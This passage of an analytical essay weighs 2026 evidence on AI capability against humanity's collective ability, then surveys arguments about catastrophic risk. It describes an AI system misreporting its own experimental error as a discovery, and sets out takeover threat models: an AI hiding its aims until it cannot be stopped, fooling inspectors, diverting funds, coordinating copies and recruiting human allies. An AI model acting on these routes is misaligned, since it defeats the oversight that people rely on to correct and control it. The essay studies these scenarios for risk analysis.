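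Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis without AI assistance and had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, one person proved the hypothesis at about the same time as the AI, so the problem was never beyond human ability. The AI proof would still be an extraordinary achievement, but it would be stronger evidence that AI can work quickly than that it can prove things humans can't.

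In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a fairly well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős, in September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. The number of results is better evidence than any single one, because a lucky match between one problem and one model's strengths can't explain hundreds of solutions. Mathematicians have never settled open questions at anything like that rate. AI systems are probably now better than the whole profession, as it actually works, at settling questions that people have already stated precisely.

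Credit is also sometimes unclear. Quanta Magazine places the Navier–Stokes work alongside earlier human results, including a 2013 simulation by Thomas Hou and Guo Luo of a fluid in a cylinder for which the equations might break down. De Toffoli and Duede recall in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that OpenAI's announcement started a heated dispute over how much the machine and the mathematicians had each contributed.

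De Toffoli and Duede make a more basic objection. A proof, they argue, has to be intelligible and give people insight, so a text that nobody can follow is not a proof in the sense that matters. The Riemann proof is vulnerable to this objection because no human has read all of it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A large team of human experts would presumably have produced an explanation along with the answer. If the task is to explain why the primes behave as they do, the machine has not yet outperformed such a team.

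The objection doesn't apply to all of the year's AI proofs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which keeps the zeros at least a fixed distance from the edges of the region where they can occur. One mathematician called its implications "staggering". Whether a proof enlightens anyone seems to depend on the proof and on how long people have had to study it.

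Mathematics also needs no laboratory. A model can try 650 ideas in a few days because a bad idea uses up only computing time, and a proof checker can reject it without waiting for an experiment. The results are therefore considerable evidence about AI's ability in the part of science that consists of thinking, but they don't show whether AI could outdo the world's laboratories at finding an antibiotic.

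### Choosing experiments in AI research

AI research is closer to laboratory science because its experiments take time and money, even though they run on computers. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured AI models' "experimental research taste", or how well they choose experiments and interpret the results. They wrote eight research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts, and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

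To separate taste from programming skill, the researchers had the person or model under test describe experiments in words. A second AI system, the same one in every run, then wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported the results. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and last up to 120 hours in total. At least two experts tried each task, designing the experiments without AI help, and the best expert attempt set the standard.

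The score is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing time the best expert needed / computing time the model needed

with both measured at the point where they reach the same result. If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model gets there in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. So it is probably better than the best expert on these tasks, but perhaps only slightly.

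For the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A second measure, which ignores computing time and compares only the quality of the final results, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. The models have become much faster at reaching an expert's level but have improved less at going beyond it. The second measure probably matters more for a contest with a civilisation, since a large group could spend longer.

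TasteVal compares the model with the best of about three people, each working alone. On the bell curve used earlier for strategic plans, the best of three plans scores about 108 and the best of 100 about 125. A model that beats the best of three people may therefore not beat the best person in a department of 100, even if everyone in the department works alone. The tasks also suit machines, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge, because they designed them to give quick feedback and to be easy to verify. Much real research gives slow feedback and is hard to verify.

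### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, sent staff into Anthropic to find out whether AI speeds up a real research organisation, which a test with eight tasks can't show. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

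METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Using models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

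A rough calculation from these figures suggests that AI has not reached Bostrom's crossover, the point after which most of a system's improvement comes from its own work. If the old pace counts as 1, the new pace is 1.9, and AI supplies 80 per cent of the extra 0.9. That is 0.72, or 38 per cent of the total. The share would be 18 per cent at METR's low figure of 1.3, and 53 per cent, just past the crossover, at its high figure of 3.

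This calculation is crude. It adds the contributions of people and machines, though each might achieve little without the other, and leaves out the help AI was already providing before October 2025. It also treats one company's models as "the system". Even so, it suggests that Anthropic was approaching the crossover in late 2026 but probably had not reached it.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that publishing it might speed up other developers. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no other compensation, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Still, readers have to trust its judgement about evidence they can't see, which METR itself says could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

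A doubled pace also does not mean that AI does as much research as Anthropic's staff could do if the company hired more people. Doubling a company's research team might also speed up its work, though probably by less than a factor of two. The finding concerns people and AI working together, whereas the civilisation sense of superintelligence is defined by a hypothetical contest between them.

### Ten forecasters against ten bots

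Planning depends partly on forecasting, the one kind of practical judgement for which AI systems have been compared directly with a group of experts. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. Both teams give probabilities for the same questions about future events and score points for accuracy.

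*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in the round from May to August 2026. The difference is not statistically significant, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93 per cent of the time if the teams were equally good. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

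Scores vary so much from one question to the next that a tie like this is consistent with a modest lead for either side. The individual rankings favour people slightly more. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine a season earlier.

Other contests have had similar results. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in July the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's own test. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but he had argued the opposite a year earlier.

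Teams of 30 or more bots did worse than the best ten, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. Presumably the weak bots lowered the average, much as weak players held back the World Team against Kasparov. Ten may therefore be close to the best team size for existing bots.

Adding more people to a forecasting team may also improve its forecasts only a little, which makes the result more relevant to the civilisation sense than a comparison with a team of ten first suggests. A united humanity that wanted to predict an election would probably ask a few dozen excellent forecasters and give them good data. If bots can match ten such people, they may not be far behind humanity as a whole, at least on questions that people can answer from public information. The contest does not test humanity's ability to gather new information, for example by commissioning opinion polls or sending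 inspectors.

Predicting events is only a small part of planning. A forecaster for the drug company might correctly put the chance of a successful trial at 30 per cent, but somebody still has to decide whether to run the trial, find hospitals to take part, and come up with an alternative if it fails.

### How long a task can AI finish?

Carrying out a plan takes sustained work, which METR measures by the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete. METR set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Its researchers collected software tasks, paid skilled people to do them and recorded how long they took. They then gave the same tasks to AI agents and fitted a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time people need:

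P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person takes to do a task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β describes how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If h is eight hours and β is 1, the agent completes 80 per cent of the tasks that take a person two hours, half of those that take eight, and 20 per cent of those that take 32. The horizon refers to the person's time, and the agent may finish much sooner.

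*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an introduction for policymakers, notes that the best models of 2023 could manage tasks that take people a few minutes. METR first estimated that the length of tasks models could manage, called the time horizon, doubled every seven months. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, by early 2026 the horizon was doubling about every three and a half months for newer models, or growing roughly tenfold a year. By late 2026 the best models could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

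The growth resembles Ngo's 2023 guess of a tenfold rise every 18 months. That rate gives a hundredfold rise in three years, close to the 96-fold rise from five minutes to an eight-hour day. But Ngo's standard was much stricter, because a t-AGI has to outperform most experts on most cognitive tasks, whereas METR's horizon is the length of software tasks at which an agent succeeds half the time. According to the post on METR's figures, developers have put disproportionate effort into coding, so the trend may not hold for other work.

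The method doesn't measure groups, but it can give a sense of the distance. The 300,000 expert-years in Genewein and colleagues' minimum come to about 75 million working days. A horizon of one day would have to double 26 times to reach that, which would take less than eight years at the recent rate and about fifteen at the original one. This is not a forecast, since nobody knows whether a trend will hold for 26 more doublings. Ngo would also object to the long end of the scale. If people can almost always break long projects into shorter parts, a machine that could handle a year's work and divide up the rest would not need the last 18 doublings.

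Measuring time horizons will soon become impractical. To test for a horizon of one year, METR would have to find many year-long tasks and pay skilled people to spend a year on each. METR has already described the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" in one of its titles.

### One research group's own work

Software tasks with a clear right answer make AI systems look more capable than they are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, instead tested models on the kind of work its own staff do. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the same requirements they would apply to a colleague's work.

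*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements. But the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

One failure is especially relevant to scientific capacity. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, which left them no room to answer in 22 per cent of the runs. It treated the missing answers as an important discovery about the models' abilities, whereas a competent researcher would have noticed the mistake and started again.

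Epoch published a second round in November with newer systems. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six systems met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve by reviewing one another.

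The gap is narrowing on some tasks. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. However, these tasks all come from one small organisation, whose staff wrote the requirements and marked the results. The staff know unwritten things about what makes a good Epoch article, so a human expert from outside might also fail at first.

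AI systems can prove the Riemann hypothesis but cannot draft an article that a small research group would publish. The most likely explanation is that proofs are easier to check. A model working on a proof can discard thousands of failed attempts because a computer can verify when one succeeds. There is no equivalent check for a cluttered graphic or a misread experiment, where judging the work takes the same skill as doing it. Williams similarly suggests that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

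### Time and group size

The table below places the year's evidence on the two axes of Ngo's (t,n)-AGI, working time and group size.

| Evidence | People on the other side | Their time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous mathematical problems | A whole field, loosely organised | Decades or more | AI settled them first, with a possible human rival on the Riemann hypothesis |
| Metaculus forecasts | A team of ten professionals | One summer of questions | No clear difference |
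| TasteVal | The best of about three experts, each alone | Up to five days | AI probably ahead |
| METR's software tasks | One skilled person | About a day or more | AI succeeds roughly half the time at its limit |
| Epoch's office work | One employee | Ordinary working tasks | AI below the required standard |

In the table, AI does best against the largest group and worst against a single employee, so there is no consistent group size above which AI stops winning. The results vary with the kind of task, above all with whether somebody has stated the problem exactly and whether a machine can check the answer. In a few fields that meet both conditions, AI already exceeds the collective effort that people actually make, though perhaps not what they could do if they organised for the purpose.

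This is far from the breadth that Ngo or Genewein and colleagues require of a superintelligence. It is unclear whether the AI systems of 2026 match even a single expert. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, which leaves out physical work and most dealings with other people. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

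The table leaves out most of what a civilisation does. None of these tests required an AI system to run a laboratory, negotiate with an opponent, or keep a plan going for years while circumstances changed. None compared a large organisation of AI agents with a large organisation of people, and the experiments with AI teams described earlier mostly compared them with single agents. A fair test for the antibiotic would compare two research institutes with the same budget and the same access to patients, one led by human scientists and the other by AI. Developing a new drug can take about ten years, so the systems of 2026 would be long out of date by the time the test ended.

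## What the comparison with all of humanity means for catastrophic risk

Anyone trying to stop a dangerous AI system would probably have help. Suppose a system that keeps a company's accounts begins diverting money for its own purposes. The bookkeeper may not notice, but the auditors, the bank, the tax authority and the police might, and in a serious enough case a government could call on its army and its scientists. The system would have to overcome all of them, so being cleverer than the bookkeeper, or any other single person, is very weak evidence that it would succeed.

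Suppose the system could fool any given inspector 99 times out of 100. If 500 inspectors checked its work independently, it would fool all of them less than 1 per cent of the time. It would fool them all much more often if they relied on records it kept, because whatever fooled one would probably fool the rest. A group is hardest to beat when its members have different sources of information and can act on what they find, as states, companies and scientific institutions often do. Many researchers who worry about catastrophic risk therefore compare AI with humanity as a whole.

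### From surpassing humanity to catastrophe

The argument that superintelligence could be catastrophic has to establish each of these claims:

1. An AI system could surpass humanity's combined capacity for science and planning.
2. It could turn this ability into power in the world.
3. Its aims could conflict with people's.
4. People could not then correct it or switch it off.

If they all hold, people could permanently lose control of their future, and perhaps their lives.

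The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that conflicting aims would make AI unlike other dangerous technologies. An AI system that sought power would try to defeat people's efforts to stop it, whereas contamination can be hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. Systems that don't seek power could also do a lot of harm, but Carlsmith thinks this harm is easier to limit because they have only the power they started with.

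People usually make a technology safe by investigating what went wrong and fixing it. This might fail against a machine that could out-plan all the investigators together, since it could anticipate the investigation. If the machine were only better than each investigator individually, a team might still catch what its members would miss alone. A superintelligence in the civilisation sense would be better than the whole team too, so this objection would not apply.

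A system's ability also affects how much a conflict between its aims and humanity's matters. A system that would probably lose a confrontation has a reason to keep cooperating despite the conflict, but that reason weakens as its chance of winning rises.

Bostrom's 2014 book divides the relevant abilities into six "superpowers", which Katja Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 8*, another post from her reading group.

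| Superpower | What the system could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and influencing what people do |
| Hacking | Getting into computer systems |
| Technology research | Inventing new technology, including weapons |
| Economic productivity | Earning money |

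An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, including rival AI systems. Only one system at a time can therefore have a given superpower. The standard also rises as everyone else improves, unlike Bostrom's civilisation baseline, which stays at its 2014 level. A system need not start with all six superpowers, since one that was good enough at AI research might be able to give itself social skills.

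Bostrom imagines a takeover in four stages. The first lasts until the crossover. In the second, the system rapidly makes itself more intelligent. In the third, it makes a long-term plan and hides its aims, because people could still stop it. It acts openly only in the fourth, when they no longer can. Humanity's combined ability matters most in the third stage, since a civilisation that noticed the deception in time could still switch the machine off.

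### Yudkowsky and Soares

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) gives the best-known and most pessimistic version of the argument. Its sixth chapter, on what would happen in a conflict with a superintelligence, is titled "We'd Lose". The book tells a story of how humanity might lose, but The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares take care to explain that their case does not depend on it. Similarly, a beginner can be confident of losing to a chess program without knowing which moves it will play.

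MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". The word "humans" is again ambiguous, but no individual has a military capacity, so the definition makes most sense as a comparison with countries or with humanity as a whole.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI system's goals to conflict with humanity's because developers don't write those goals into it line by line. *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Clearer Thinking's interview with Soares, describes such systems as "grown" rather than "crafted", with drives that emerge from training and may be alien to people. MIRI adds that "power, influence, and resources further most AI goals", so a system might seek power whatever its other goals.

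*A critique of MIRI's The Problem* objects that MIRI says very little about what these goals would be or why a system would develop them. It also calls the argument incoherent, because power means power over somebody and a machine that had killed everyone would have nobody to rule. This second objection is weak because a machine could want land, energy and computers without wanting subjects. The first is more serious. MIRI doesn't need to name a particular goal, since its claim is meant to cover nearly any goal, but developers don't pick goals at random. If training reliably produced systems that wanted to stay within limits people set, it would not matter that most other conceivable goals give a system reason to seize power.

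Even people who take the danger very seriously often express less certainty than the book's title does. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, as saying he would tell governments there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he put his own estimate of the threat above 50 per cent. The gap suggests there is little evidence for choosing a number.

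### Aguirre's slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre, who proposed the demanding definition of AGI discussed earlier, says in *Control Inversion* (2025) that people have meaningful control of an AI system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that they could do none of these reliably with a superintelligence.

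Aguirre's first reason is the same as Carlsmith's, that control would pit people against a faster and more capable opponent. But he thinks control would fail even if the machine's aims matched people's perfectly. He asks the reader to imagine a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the normal rate while running a fast-growing company. A one-hour meeting takes more than two days of the company's time, a night's sleep takes nearly 17 days, and a year gives the executive only about a week to think.

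*Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025) describes how the well-meaning employees would find ways to work around the executive, because the company could not keep waiting for decisions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the analogy "quite persuasive".

The analogy requires much less than superintelligence in the civilisation sense. The executive could be cleverer than everyone in the company and still lose control, because the difference in speed alone causes the problem. Adding 49 equally slow colleagues would let the board examine more issues at once, but each decision would take just as long.

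Slow owners do control fast organisations to some extent. Shareholders may meet only once a year, yet they can dismiss a company's managers. They can do this because auditors, regulators and courts work at the same speed as the company. People overseeing a very fast AI system would need other fast AI systems that they could trust to do the auditing.

Losing control of a machine whose aims matched people's might not be a catastrophe. But its owners could not correct it if they had misjudged its aims or if their own wishes changed. Aguirre accepts that people might be able to control a superintelligence if they built it very slowly and proved mathematically that each part was safe, but he says this would require an almost complete reversal of current practice. Otherwise, in his view, the first developer to build one would not keep control of it for long, if at all.

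### Could human-level AI be enough?

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems with ordinary human abilities could overthrow humanity if, for some reason, they cooperated to do so. He thought there could soon be enough of them to win, so the danger did not depend on machines being much cleverer than people.

His estimate starts from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that developers build a human-level AI around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the developer then used the same amount of computing to run copies, it could run them for a total of

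10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky put this at 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. It is also about 25 times the number of full-time researchers alive today. He treated the figure as a starting point because the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

The estimate depends heavily on the two inputs. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy was a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using hers would cut the number of copies to about 30 million. He said that using all her central estimates would strengthen his case but put the date further off. He also assumed that each copy could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a self-described non-specialist's reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, found his conclusion plausible but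 doubted that it needed so many copies.

Karnofsky is right that no single machine has to be a genius, so catastrophe doesn't require superintelligence in the individual sense. But if hundreds of millions of copies defeated humanity by out-planning and out-inventing it, the group would have met the civilisation standard, at least in the abilities that decided the contest. Karnofsky's argument therefore doesn't settle whether machines would have to surpass humanity as a group to cause a catastrophe.

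The argument depends more on the copies cooperating than on how many there are. One objection is that many companies and governments would have AI systems, so no single actor could bring down civilisation. Karnofsky replied that a balance of power among people would not help if the machines sided with one another, because the total strength of AI would then be set against the total strength of humanity. Copies of one model might well share aims, but systems from rival developers might not. The teams of AI agents described earlier also struggled to coordinate on tasks much simpler than a rebellion, even though people wanted them to succeed.

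A machine may not need a large lead either. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that an AI system would only have to be "slightly more consistently good at making decisions" than any combination of people opposing it, because small advantages compound. Suppose a system starts with 1 per cent of the world's resources, and the ratio between its resources and everyone else's grows by 2 per cent in each round of competition. It draws level after 232 rounds. People would have more than two centuries to notice and respond if each round takes a year, but less than eight months if each takes a day. A slight advantage is therefore dangerous mainly when the competition moves fast or nobody interrupts it.

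### Dangerous technology in anyone's hands

The scientist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the debate concentrates too much on machines escaping control. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, whether people or machines used it. He draws on Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the possibility that some cheap, easily made technology could destroy civilisation. Nobody knows of such a technology today, but an AI system that greatly accelerated science might find one centuries sooner than people would have, or one they would never have found.

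Nielsen thinks developers could not keep only the useful discoveries, because deep knowledge of nature has good and bad uses. Quantum mechanics helped produce modern medicine and computer chips, but also nuclear weapons. A developer can train its system to refuse dangerous requests, but others can build systems that comply. He therefore considers alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, an unstable protection. Alignment work may even hasten the danger. Developers used human feedback to make chatbots more polite, which helped make ChatGPT a success and set off a race to build more powerful systems.

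This argument doesn't require a machine that surpasses humanity. A system could be worse than the world's scientists in almost every field and still put one dangerous technology within reach of a small group. The risk depends on how well everyone else can defend against what that group can do with the system's help, and defenders may have to stop every attempt because a single success could be enough.

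Nielsen says the best reply is that institutions adapt. Governments phased out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, for example, and the same AI systems could provide better defences. He agrees that this will work for a while but fears discoveries will eventually come too fast. Experts can misjudge new technology badly. Admiral William Leahy, citing his expertise in explosives, told President Truman the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls that the designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15.

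Nielsen concedes that someone in 5000 BCE might have thought that giving each person a thousand times as much destructive power would ruin the world. Instead, people developed the rule of law and other ways to restrain one another. He doesn't think it safe to assume that they will do so again soon enough.

A commenter on a forum copy of Nielsen's essay *ASI existential risk* replied that imperfect defences only delay the danger, whereas an aligned superintelligence could provide a lasting solution. But it might have to dominate others to keep them from building dangerous systems. Nielsen thinks the alternative to one organisation's total dominance is several superintelligences with conflicting aims. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries and giving many parties access to the best AI. This would make it harder for one group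 to seize power, but wider access also makes the misuse Nielsen fears more likely.

### Intellect and power

A machine that surpassed humanity's science and planning would not automatically control anything. Intellect is the ability to discover things and make good plans, but power, the ability to bring about what one wants, also takes money, equipment, access and other people's cooperation. Similarly, a perfect chess player with only a king and a pawn will normally lose to a competent beginner with a full set of pieces.

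The economist Jakub Growiec includes one such resource in his description of superintelligence. In *On visions of a good future for humanity* (2026), he imagines a machine that is more capable than entire companies and societies and has enough computing power to use its abilities at scale. He says it could take control of the decisions that shape civilisation. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power, and asks as a separate question whether people would then lose theirs.

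Bostrom supports the link between intellect and power by noting that a fairly small improvement in mental abilities over other apes came before an enormous gain in human power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review Grace quotes, answered that a much larger increase in brain size had occurred before humans appeared, without any such effect. Bostrom compares people facing a superintelligence to a mouse facing a man. Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse but does not control how mice live.

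The earlier arguments about shared knowledge also weaken Bostrom's inference, since culture may explain much of the gain. But a participant in Grace's group pointed out in its favour that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

Power can also depend on rules that other people can change. One participant worried about an AI system so good at trading shares that it came to own much of the world's wealth. Another answered that governments would close the stock markets first. This reply is persuasive if governments would notice the problem early and agree on what to do. Closing the markets would be much harder if the system's owners included many powerful people, or if pensions depended on its profits.

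People may also give a machine power without a struggle. Nielsen points out that they already let automated systems trade shares and guide missiles, and that the Soviet Union designed a system called Dead Hand to launch its nuclear weapons if its leaders were killed. He doubts that people could simply switch off a superintelligence their economies depended on. Karnofsky accepts that the threat of being switched off would make a takeover harder for AI systems, but expects a large population of them to find a way around it.

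Human hands may be the hardest thing for machines to replace. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation published by the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, discuss when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning that it could maintain and expand its own mines, power stations and chip factories if all humans died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median guess is 50 years, and he thinks it might never happen.

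Lee argues that today's robots have clumsy hands and break down too often. He also thinks that if all the employees of the world's chip factories vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, it might take decades to restart production, because so much of what the workers know is not written down. Cotra replies that companies have commercial reasons to train AI systems on that knowledge, and that more intelligent systems would learn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware, in which case better AI would remove much of the obstacle.

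A machine that aims to survive and needs people to keep its power stations running has a strong reason to keep them alive, but much less reason to leave them in charge. Cotra and Lee agree that AI systems might one day run a society by telling people what to do through earpieces, years before robots could do all the work. Lee thinks this would need tens of millions of people to cooperate, and hopes they would refuse. Dependence on human labour is therefore better protection against extinction than against losing control. It gives no protection against people who use AI to make weapons, or against a system that does not aim to survive.

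### AI on humanity's side

People would have other AI systems to help them against a hostile superintelligence. A comment on *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its case, argues that it matters a great deal whether AI systems of roughly human ability exist for several years before much more capable ones. If they do, people can use them to find security flaws, monitor other AI systems and study how to make them safe. A more capable system would then have to surpass humanity and its AI tools combined, as Bostrom's definition of a superpower already requires.

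How much this helps depends on whether the tools are reliable. Suppose humanity has 1,000 units of capability, its AI tools add 800, and a hostile system has 1,500. Humanity and its tools are ahead by 1,800 to 1,500. If half the tools turn out to help the hostile system instead, humanity falls behind by 1,400 to 1,900. Tools that merely stopped working would do less damage than tools helping the hostile system. Using tools from several developers, trained in different ways, would be safer because they would be less likely to share a fault.

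### A divided humanity

A machine could also win without matching humanity's total capability, because people have never put their whole effort into one cause. It would face only the part of humanity that opposed it, and some people would take its side.

In the same units, suppose a hostile system has a capability of only 40. Of humanity's 1,000 units, people use 50 to stop it, 20 to help it for money or out of conviction, and 930 for everything else. The system and its helpers then have 60 units against 50, although the system alone has only 4 per cent of humanity's capability. If people recognised the danger and put 200 units into stopping it, they would easily outmatch it. A weak system would therefore have to stay hidden and keep its opponents divided, which a system more capable than a united humanity would not need to do.

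*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, gives the example of Hernán Cortés, who reached the Aztec Empire with a small force and defeated it largely by allying with peoples who resented its rule. His own men did not have to be stronger than the empire, because the coalition he joined could defeat it. The analogy is loose, since smallpox also killed many of the empire's defenders, Cortés's allies already had armies when he arrived, and a machine would have to find allies of its own. But a machine could offer money, inventions or military advice to one side in an existing conflict, and that side might accept even if it knew the risk. The Spanish also wanted the labour of the people they conquered, which a machine with enough robots would not need.

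Bostrom's book gives a more abstract measure of how much opposition matters. He asks what abilities a patient, careful and internally united agent with no opponents would need to eventually take over much of the reachable universe. He thinks present-day human intelligence would be enough. On this view, people are already intelligent enough to do almost anything but lack unity.

Governments would find it easier to prevent a dangerous machine than to fight one, but prevention also takes cooperation. A participant in Grace's group recalled the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put nuclear technology under an international agency. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have the bomb, refused because it expected the other members to outvote it. Another participant feared that governments would publicly support a ban on superintelligence while secretly paying to develop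 it, because the first to build it might gain a decisive advantage. If Aguirre is right that the first developer would soon lose control, that advantage does not exist, but each government would have to believe this to have a reason to stop.
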